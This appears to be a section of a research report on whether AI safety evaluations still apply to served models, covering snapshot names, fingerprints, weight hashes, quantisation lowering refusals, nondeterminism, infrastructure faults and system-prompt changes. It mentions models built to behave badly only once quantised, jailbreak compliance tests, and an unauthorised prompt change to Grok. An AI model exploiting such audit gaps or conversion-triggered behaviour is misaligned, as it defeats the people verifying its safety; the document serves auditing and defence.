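OpenAI has disclosed several changes of this sort. In February 2026 it altered the software that runs GPT-5.2, which made the model about 40% faster, and stated that the weights were unchanged. In March it fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4 by updating the image encoder, the component that turns pictures into a form the model can process, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. A larger bug weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September. OpenAI fixed it three days later without changing either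 model's name, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had tested image tasks before the fix had results affected by a bug that later users did not encounter, and would know this only from the changelog.

A snapshot name also stops working when the provider retires the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. For those 143 days, an auditor could have retested the model only through Amazon, where the software around the model may differ from Anthropic's.

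The LessWrong essay *the name is not the model* describes a June 2026 test suggesting that behaviour can vary a great deal under one snapshot name. The author sent the same 100 harmful requests at the same time to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers. Both routes used the same system prompt, which told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven AI models graded the answers. By their median rating, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

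That comparison used a name that could have meant different snapshots on the two routes. The author therefore repeated it on two OpenRouter routes that both reported the same dated version. The compliance rate was about 27% on one route and a few percent on the other. For 25 requests, the first route returned a compliant response and the second a refusal, and no request showed the reverse. OpenRouter's compliance rate for the dated version also fell over time, with five measurements over twelve days giving 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. With 100 requests per run, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points between two runs.

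The cause is unknown. Turning off the filters that Google lets customers control made no difference, so it could be other filters, hidden prompts, different weights or something in OpenRouter's own systems. The labels for the two routes also came from OpenRouter, so the author could not confirm where the requests went. The test covered one model, one router and an unusual prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are, but it does show that the same version string can accompany very different refusal rates.

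### OpenAI's system fingerprint

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced system_fingerprint, an identifier more specific than a snapshot name. The API returns this short code with each answer, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* defines it as representing the backend configuration that the model runs with. Developers could send a fixed seed, a number that makes the random choice of tokens repeatable, and check the fingerprint for backend changes that might alter their results. OpenAI (2023) warned that answers could occasionally differ even if the seed and fingerprint both matched.

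Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100 from one account and one IP address in the United States, always with the same prompt, the same seed and a temperature of zero. Everything on the user's side that might affect the fingerprint stayed the same, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

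| Model name in the request | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

No name came close to a single fingerprint, and that includes the four dated snapshots. A short calculation shows what this means for an auditor. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the shares of the different fingerprints, and *m* the largest share. Two observations picked at random match with probability

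*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … ≤ *m*(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …) = *m*

Even for the most stable of the six model names, two randomly chosen fingerprints would match at most 18.8% of the time. An auditor who compared a fingerprint from the test with one from a later answer would usually see a mismatch, even if nothing relevant to the audit had changed.

The survey shows that the backend configuration OpenAI reported kept varying under a pinned name, but not that the weights or the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI has never published exactly what goes into the fingerprint, and a different type of chip or a minor software update might be enough to alter it. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names resolves stably enough to support an evaluation claim. However, they define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, and a changed fingerprint does not show that a difference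 was material. The evidence more firmly supports the conclusion that an auditor cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the system is still the same.

The fingerprint does carry some information. The alias gpt-4o and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 fingerprints, 94% of those seen for the snapshot, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed there. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no fingerprint with any other name. An outsider who collected enough fingerprints could probably have noticed if OpenAI moved the alias to another snapshot, but OpenAI sets the fingerprint and could return any value. OpenAI also now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer Responses API, which GPT-6 Astra requires for any task that uses tools.

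### Tracing an answer back to its evaluation

Even a stable snapshot name helps only if the safety documents use it. Abraham and Bucknall checked this by applying a 29-question scorecard to nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Google, Cohere and AI21. They tried to connect each company's most recent safety document to the model then on offer. They counted a connection only if the document named a unique identifier for the tested model, the identifier worked in the API, and the document described the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

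| What the public can see | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that users can pin | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias means | 2 |
| A safety document that names the tested snapshot | 1, in part |
| A way to trace an API answer to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 |

Even a well-documented model can lack a clear link between its safety scores and a specific version. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives scores for several variants, under names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not say which snapshot produced each score, so an auditor who queries the dated version cannot know whether the published scores apply to it.

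OpenAI could close that gap by adding one line to the card, as Anthropic has largely done. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall gave the card only partial credit because some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest score across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. The gap in the last row of the table is harder to close. An API response includes a model name, but the provider supplies it, and none of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to check it against the weights, system prompt and filters in use.

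None of the seven companies that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using at a given time. An auditor might therefore pin a snapshot through the API, test it thoroughly, and still not know whether the results apply to the same company's chatbot.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again, so we don't know how far two raters would agree. At least one count is uncertain, because the paper gives both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The zeros deserve more confidence than the totals, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples and anyone could refute a zero by producing one. They collected most of the evidence around May 2026, and companies may have improved their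 documents since.

A separate review, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, also presented at ICML in 2026, examined public documents from 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None met its full standard either, which required a versioned name for the tested model, an identifier for the served version in the API, and a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to new tests or narrow the earlier claims. A provider with excellent identifiers could fail on the last point alone, so this result is weaker evidence about identifiers than Abraham and Bucknall's. Both reviews rely on public documents, so their agreement makes a misreading of those documents less likely but adds no evidence about what providers do internally.

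The 13-provider review also included four small tests of live systems. Behaviour varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated testing with fixed settings. The variation between languages could occur without any change of system, since a single model may be more cautious in one language than in another. A difference in configuration is a plausible cause of the other variations, but there was too little public information to trace the variation to any particular mechanism.

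### What a content hash adds

A hash removes the need to trust whoever assigned the name. Replicate, one of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps earlier versions available through its API. An evaluator can record the hash at the time of the test and request that exact version months later. None of the other fifteen companies in the study offered anything equivalent. Replicate's example suggests that exact identifiers are feasible at commercial scale, although keeping every old version available requires a company to store them all and be able to run them on request.

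Even developers who keep their weights secret could publish a hash of them, because nobody can feasibly reconstruct the weights from it. The hash would commit them to one file, so in a later dispute they could not give investigators a safer model and claim it was the one tested.

A published hash does not prove that the host is running the hashed file. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who has recorded a Replicate hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one evaluated. That is true only if Replicate loads the file that the hash identifies, and a user cannot compute the hash of the weights from the text they receive. A host could display the correct hash while running a different model, either deliberately to save money or accidentally through a faulty deployment script. To rule this out, the auditor needs access to the servers, or secure hardware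 that reports what it has loaded.

The auditor also has to decide what to hash. In the Gemini test, a hash of the weights might have matched on both routes even though one complied with several times as many harmful requests as the other. Software developers handle a similar problem with a lockfile, a list of the exact version of every package a program depends on, often with a hash for each. An equivalent for an AI system would list hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the filter and the settings. A hash of the whole list would change if any item did. In the invented example, the new filter of 1 April would change the list's hash, and a customer reading the audit in May could see that the hash no longer matched, provided the company had updated its list honestly.

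A longer list catches more changes but also raises more false alarms, because a hash cannot show whether a difference matters. If the list included the type of chip and the exact build of the serving software, the combined hash might change as often as OpenAI's fingerprints did, and auditors would learn to ignore it. This problem arises even with the weights, because hosts often convert them to a more compact numerical format before serving them. The converted file has a different hash from the file the auditor tested, whether or not the conversion damaged the model's behaviour.

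## Weight conversion, inference software and hardware

Before deployment, engineers have to convert the tested weights into a form that runs quickly on the available chips. They may merge in weight changes from extra training, round the weights to a smaller numerical format, load the result into an inference engine (the program that runs the model) and compile parts of it for a particular chip. The model usually keeps its name. When a developer publishes the weights, outside hosts do this work too, and volunteers upload converted copies. An auditor who tested the original file relies on all of these people not to have changed the behaviour that was tested.

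### Tokenizers and chat templates

A model's answers depend on more than its weights. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the chat template adds markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests in this format, so a host that uses the wrong template presents requests in a form that the training may not have covered. Checking a hash of the weights alone would not detect the wrong template.

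Chat templates can go missing during conversion. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the original Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-bit copy, and had to supply the original's template for the copy. It also left out one score for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss because the test software failed to parse the model's answer format, so the score would have reflected the parser more than the model. A prompt can also change without anyone editing the template. Llama-3.2-3B's template includes a date, which Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had to hold constant so that runs would be comparable.

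### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. The Beam model's 501 billion weights take up 934 GiB at 16 bits, 469 GiB in an 8-bit version and about 274 GiB in a mostly 4-bit version, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Four bits can represent only 16 values. A simple conversion program divides each weight in a small group by a common step size and rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7. The engine later multiplies these whole numbers by the step size to recover approximate weights. In the invented group below, the largest weight is 0.70, so the program sets the step size to 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

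| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.26 | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| Stored whole number | 7 | −3 | 3 | −2 |
| Weight after conversion | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Rounding error | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Suppose that these weights produce a score that decides how an answer begins, with a refusal if the score is positive and with compliance if it is negative. For a request that produces the inputs 1, 3, 2 and 3:

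original score = 0.70 × 1 − 0.26 × 3 + 0.34 × 2 − 0.17 × 3 = 0.09

score after conversion = 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 2 − 0.20 × 3 = −0.20

No weight changed by more than 0.04, yet the model now complies. For another request, with inputs 2, 1, −1 and 0, the errors cancel and the score stays at 0.80. Rounding therefore matters most for requests that were already close to the threshold for complying, and the direction of the change depends on how the errors combine with the inputs.

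A larger step can round more weights to zero. If one weight in the group were 7.0, the step would be 1.0 and weights 2, 3 and 4 would all become zero. Converters limit this by using small groups. Beam's 4-bit format has a separate scale for every 16 values. Reflection's engineers chose each scale to minimise the error in the model's output on sample data, mostly recordings of software-engineering sessions.

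The order of the steps can matter too. Companies often customise a model by training an adapter, a small set of numbers to add to its weights. If an adapter adds 0.02 to weight 3, an engineer who merges the adapter before rounding gets 0.36, which rounds to 0.4, while one who rounds first and then adds gets 0.32. Their weights differ, though both could accurately say they serve the same model with the same adapter at 4 bits.

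### Accuracy usually survives

Published tests mostly show small losses of accuracy. On average over 22 benchmarks, Beam's 8-bit version scored 0.03 points higher than the original and its 4-bit version 0.45 points lower. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a 4-bit format lowered scores by 0.6 points for a model with 375 billion weights and 1.1 points for one with 32 billion, but cautions that its short tests don't establish accuracy on very long inputs. Averages can also hide uneven losses. The 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B in *Inference for Reasoning Models* lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge and 3.8 on school mathematics. Each test had 200 questions, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

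Versions with scores this close can still give different answers. When Reflection fed the same text to the original Beam and its 4-bit version, the most likely token differed between them at about 3% of positions. In a 1,000-token answer, that would be about 30 places where their outputs could diverge.

### Refusals can change in either direction

Beam's refusal rate and its compliance with harmless requests also changed little. The original refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the 8-bit version 89.7% and the 4-bit version 88.5%. These percentages are averages over all kinds of harm, so a rise for one kind could hide a fall for another.

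Smaller models have fared much worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with at most about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, a standard measure of answer quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. An engineer who checked only quality would have approved all nine. The largest fall was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B whose quality score rose by 8 points. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the rise is more likely an artifact of the quality measure.

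Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample data to choose the rounded values. None of the 22 combinations in GGUF, a format popular on personal computers, was among the nine at 4 bits or more. Other studies do not support a fixed ranking of methods by safety, so AWQ and GPTQ may not be worse in general. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared three 4-bit methods on two models. QUIK was the safest method for Llama (93.3% of answers were safe, against 93.1% for the original model) but the least safe for Mistral (76.4% against 84.8%), where AWQ did best.

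The wider literature is just as divided. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every quantisation technique it tested weakened safety, while *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviewed earlier work and described as inconclusive the results for post-training quantisation.

Kaya's experiments may explain the disagreement. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and two changed in opposite directions at 4 bits. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed only when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. It then continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, as judged by another AI model. When Kaya labelled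 a sample of the answers, the increase was 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The third model showed no significant change.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the real ones changed the models in both directions, and the changes averaged close to zero. Subtracting the real errors appeared to reverse each change, and doubling them made it larger. In the invented group of four weights, subtracting the errors would likewise raise the score from 0.09 to 0.38. The direction of the change thus depends on the particular errors a conversion makes, and two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ because their errors differ.

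Engineers often check a copy by comparing its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts a reference text, with the original's. This check takes little compute but may miss such a change. When Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's predictions hardly changed, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit copy showed a significant change in its compliance rate, and comparing every 4-bit copy directly with the original.

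Beam's size may partly explain its better result, but the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of size. Reflection rounded only part of the model to 4 bits and left the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, at 16 bits.

A change of the size Kaya found would matter to the auditor in the invented example. If rounding raised the bare model's compliance from 10% to 20% and the filter still stopped nine in ten harmful answers, users would see a rate of 2%, twice what the auditor reported.

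### Rounding that leaves the weights alone

A host can also quantise the key-value cache, where the engine keeps intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid computing them again. This cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, and engines offer settings that store it at 8 or 4 bits. These settings do not change the weight file, so its hash would still match the auditor's.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measures how quantizing the KV cache affects refusals in eleven models. On vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, one 8-bit cache setting turned 30.3% of a Qwen model's refusals into compliance, and a more precise 8-bit setting turned 7.1%. With a simulated 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Gemma-2 lost under 1% of its refusals at 3 bits but 92% at 2 bits. Testing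 a model at one cache precision therefore gives little assurance about its refusals at the next lower precision.

Xu and colleagues trace many of these failures to the problem with the 7.0 weight above. A few large values set the step size, and rounding then erases the small values that carry the refusal signal. Finer steps restored most refusals in some models, but in others the engine had to keep certain layers at full precision.

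The first layer was the most sensitive in Qwen2.5-7B. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) also found that reasoning models of the Qwen2 family collapse with an 8-bit cache unless the engine protects that layer. One model's perplexity rose from about 6 to 231, which is easy to notice. Mistral's lost refusals are more dangerous to an audit because the usual measurements look normal. An 8-bit cache is not always harmful. Beam's 8-bit version used one in its benchmark runs, and its scores held steady.

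### Models built to change on conversion

The damage described so far is accidental, but researchers have also built models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised, as Kaya and Kadadekar note. The person who converts such a model may be honest and follow the standard procedure. No test of the original file can show that the converted one behaves well, so the auditor has to test the version that users will get.

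### What hosts disclose

To test the version of a model that a hosting company serves, an auditor needs to know which version it is. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the numerical precision of the models it serves. It listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as running in the 4-bit format MXFP4, while Groq offered the same weights without stating a precision. However, Together AI's terms of service prohibit benchmarking, which restricts auditors from testing the models it hosts.

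Stating a model's precision helps identify the copy being run, but it isn't enough. Kaya compared two copies of Qwen2.5-3B that both used 5 bits per weight on average. When given the start of a harmful answer, one copy continued it 4.1 points more often than the original model did, while the other showed no significant change. To identify a copy, a host would have to publish a hash of the converted file and separately state the cache setting.

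### Why identical requests get different answers

The same request can produce different answers even if the host never changes a file or a setting. Part of this variation is intended and comes from the temperature setting. But answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the stack always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on Qwen-3-235B produced 80 distinct answers.

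The cause lies in how computers add. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, rounding removes each 0.4. In the second, the 0.4s are added together first, so their sum is large enough to affect the result. A language model adds up millions of products for every token. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

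Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, gives varying server load as the main reason that the order of additions varies. Engines process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects which kernel, a small program for one operation, the software chooses and how that kernel divides up the sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Many programmers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's parallel units finish at unpredictable times. The paper shows that this cannot fully explain the variation, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time.

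Engineers can remove this effect with kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, all runs then gave the same answer, but the time for one job rose from 26 seconds to 42. The slowdown may be shrinking, since DeepSeek has reported very little with its own version.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested the possible causes of randomness one at a time, using ordinary inference engines on Nvidia chips. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip model, software, numerical format and batch size were fixed, even on different physical chips of the same model. The only real randomness came from certain kernels for integer-quantised weights, where parallel units add to the same total in whatever order they finish. All other apparent randomness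 came from conditions that a provider could record.

Cankaya also compared how much each condition changed the model's internal values. The numerical format had the largest effect, followed by the software that computes attention and then the chip model. Batch size and the way engineers split the model across chips were among the conditions with the smallest effects. In one model, an older and a newer release of Nvidia's libraries gave internal values that differed by 1 to 5%.

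This order is convenient for an auditor. Batch size changes from moment to moment but has a small effect. A change of format has a larger effect, but it is a decision by the host, and outsiders can look for signs of it in the answers. However, the ranking is rough and concerns numbers inside the model. Kaya's results show that a larger change in those numbers does not necessarily mean a larger change in refusals.

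Researchers still disagree about whether the content of other users' requests, and not just their number, can affect an answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it could in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. If those parts have limited capacity, one user's tokens can displace another's. Cankaya varied the content of neighbouring requests and never saw an effect. Whether content matters may depend on whether the inference engine imposes such limits.

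To reproduce an output exactly, an auditor would need the chip model, the weights in the served format, the division of work across chips, the software versions and the batch size at every step. Without those records, the auditor has to compare rates. In Kaya's tests, an 8-bit copy changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate stayed about the same. If the invented model complied with 100 of 1,000 requests on Monday and a partly different 100 on Tuesday, that difference alone would not be evidence that anyone had changed the model.

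### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Software faults can cause more than tiny numerical differences. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate infrastructure faults and says that the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and aims for equal quality on all three.

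| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix on 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| Compiler bug in token selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

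The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming context window (the amount of text a model can take in) of a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased that share, and it peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got consistently poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

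The second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to an English question might have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, or code the model wrote might contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero. The model computed probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler ran some of the operations at 32 bits. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token could disagree and drop it, so the engineers added a workaround.

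In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. This method was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and configurations it returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

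Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked samples by hand and released changes to small groups first, but none of this caught the faults. Anthropic says that its evaluations were noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final scores looked normal. It also says that each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

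An evaluation can easily miss such a fault. Suppose that, in the invented example, misrouted requests had a compliance rate of 2% instead of 1%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would be 1.008%, and even with 16% it would be only 1.16%. A test of 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points at these rates, so neither increase would stand out, even though some users would face twice the reported rate.

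An auditor who tested Claude through Amazon's or Google's services could not have found the second and third faults, which did not affect those services. Anthropic's account describes poorer answers but does not report whether refusals changed, so it is unclear how much the faults affected safety. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

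### Kimi K2 on different hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, and many hosts serve it. Moonshot's public test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, measures how closely these hosts match its own service. As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains, the test sends each host the same set of conversations, in which the model can use tools, and compares the responses with Moonshot's. It records whether the model called a tool at the same points and whether each call followed the required format.

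Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached a similarity of only 61 to 72%. Answers vary from run to run, so this does not mean that a third of the hosts' answers were wrong. For a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot set its threshold at 73%. In the November 2025 test of that model, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 valid tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703. Every Fireworks call had the right format, so checking the format alone would have shown no difference.

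A host can get poor results from a model without cutting costs. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's service as closely as possible by running Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls with no format errors, but the engineer's first attempt gave very different results.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* has since added checks of image handling and a set of mathematics problems whose long answers expose cache bugs and quantisation losses that short tests miss. The company also works with the developers of vLLM and other engines to fix faults at the source, and gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their systems before release. These tests cover skill and tool use, so a host could pass them all with a copy of the model whose refusals had shifted, just as Kadadekar's nine combinations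 passed on quality.

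## System prompts, safety filters, tools and routing between models

Even if a host converts and runs the weights correctly, users may not get the behaviour that the auditor measured, because behaviour also depends on the instructions, filters, tools and routing rules around the model. Many of these are text files and settings that an employee can edit and deploy within minutes without changing the weights or their hash.

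### What each layer does to a request

When a programmer types "fix this bug" into a coding product, the product's software also sends the model a system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and some or all of the earlier conversation. It sets the reasoning effort too, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that safety filters in Anthropic's products check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

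Tools determine what the model can do, and the wording of their descriptions can also affect an evaluation's result. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a tool with an input field for the model's reasoning can cause a refusal, because one filter checks for attempts to extract that reasoning. A customer could therefore change the refusal rate by adding or removing such a field.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much a system prompt can change a model's behavior. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 through the API without a system prompt, 3.06% of its answers to harmful requests gave some help. With the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chatbot, that figure fell to 1.49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. A product's prompt does not always make a model safer. In long conversations that tested child safety, Fable 5 behaved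 appropriately 88% of the time through the API and 96% on claude.ai, while the older Sonnet 4.6 did so 92% of the time through the API and 85% on claude.ai.

Anthropic also used the claude.ai prompt to correct faults in the model, such as overly specific guidance on taking illegal drugs. A business that builds on the API does not get that correction unless it writes its own. An auditor therefore has to state whether a result covers the bare model, one product, or every route by which users reach the model. A claim about every route fails as soon as one route changes. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 safety results a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models.

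### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK.

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
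| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a deliberate decision by Anthropic to make medium effort the default for Opus 4.6. At high effort, the model sometimes worked for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the product. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company later called the change the wrong tradeoff and reversed it.

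The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps recently processed prompts in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. A session loses this saving after an hour without activity, so the engineers decided to delete its old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. The model kept working with less and less record of its decisions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools.

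The third change came with the launch of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Engineers added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, the engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

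Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Some employees used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features instead of the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was a trial of message queuing on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software tests. Finding its cause took more than a week.

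An outside auditor could easily have missed all three changes. None of them was active between 10 and 16 April. An auditor who tested Claude Code in February and again that week would probably have got similar results, although users had spent the previous five weeks with an altered product. A 3% drop is also hard to detect. An auditor needs nearly 3,000 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77%, though fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

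Anthropic reports that the API was unaffected, so results for Opus 4.6 measured through the API still held. Results for the February version of Claude Code did not apply for most of the period up to 20 April, and neither did any claim meant to cover Opus 4.6 on every route.

Users' records provided some independent evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. This matches the symptoms Anthropic describes, although its account does not confirm every detail. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more staff use the public version.

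### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

Anthropic's engineers made their changes through the company's normal process, but at xAI someone bypassed that company's process. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprints, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

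xAI reversed the change and announced the result of its investigation the next day, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It said that the change had circumvented its review process, but did not name the person responsible, publish the altered text or explain how the change got through. This was also not the first such case. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

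If xAI's account is right, test results for the bot on X no longer held, even if the auditor had tested it the day before. Results for the bare model and for any product with a different prompt were unaffected. Anyone relying on the results for the bot had to trust every employee who could edit its prompt and the review process meant to constrain them.

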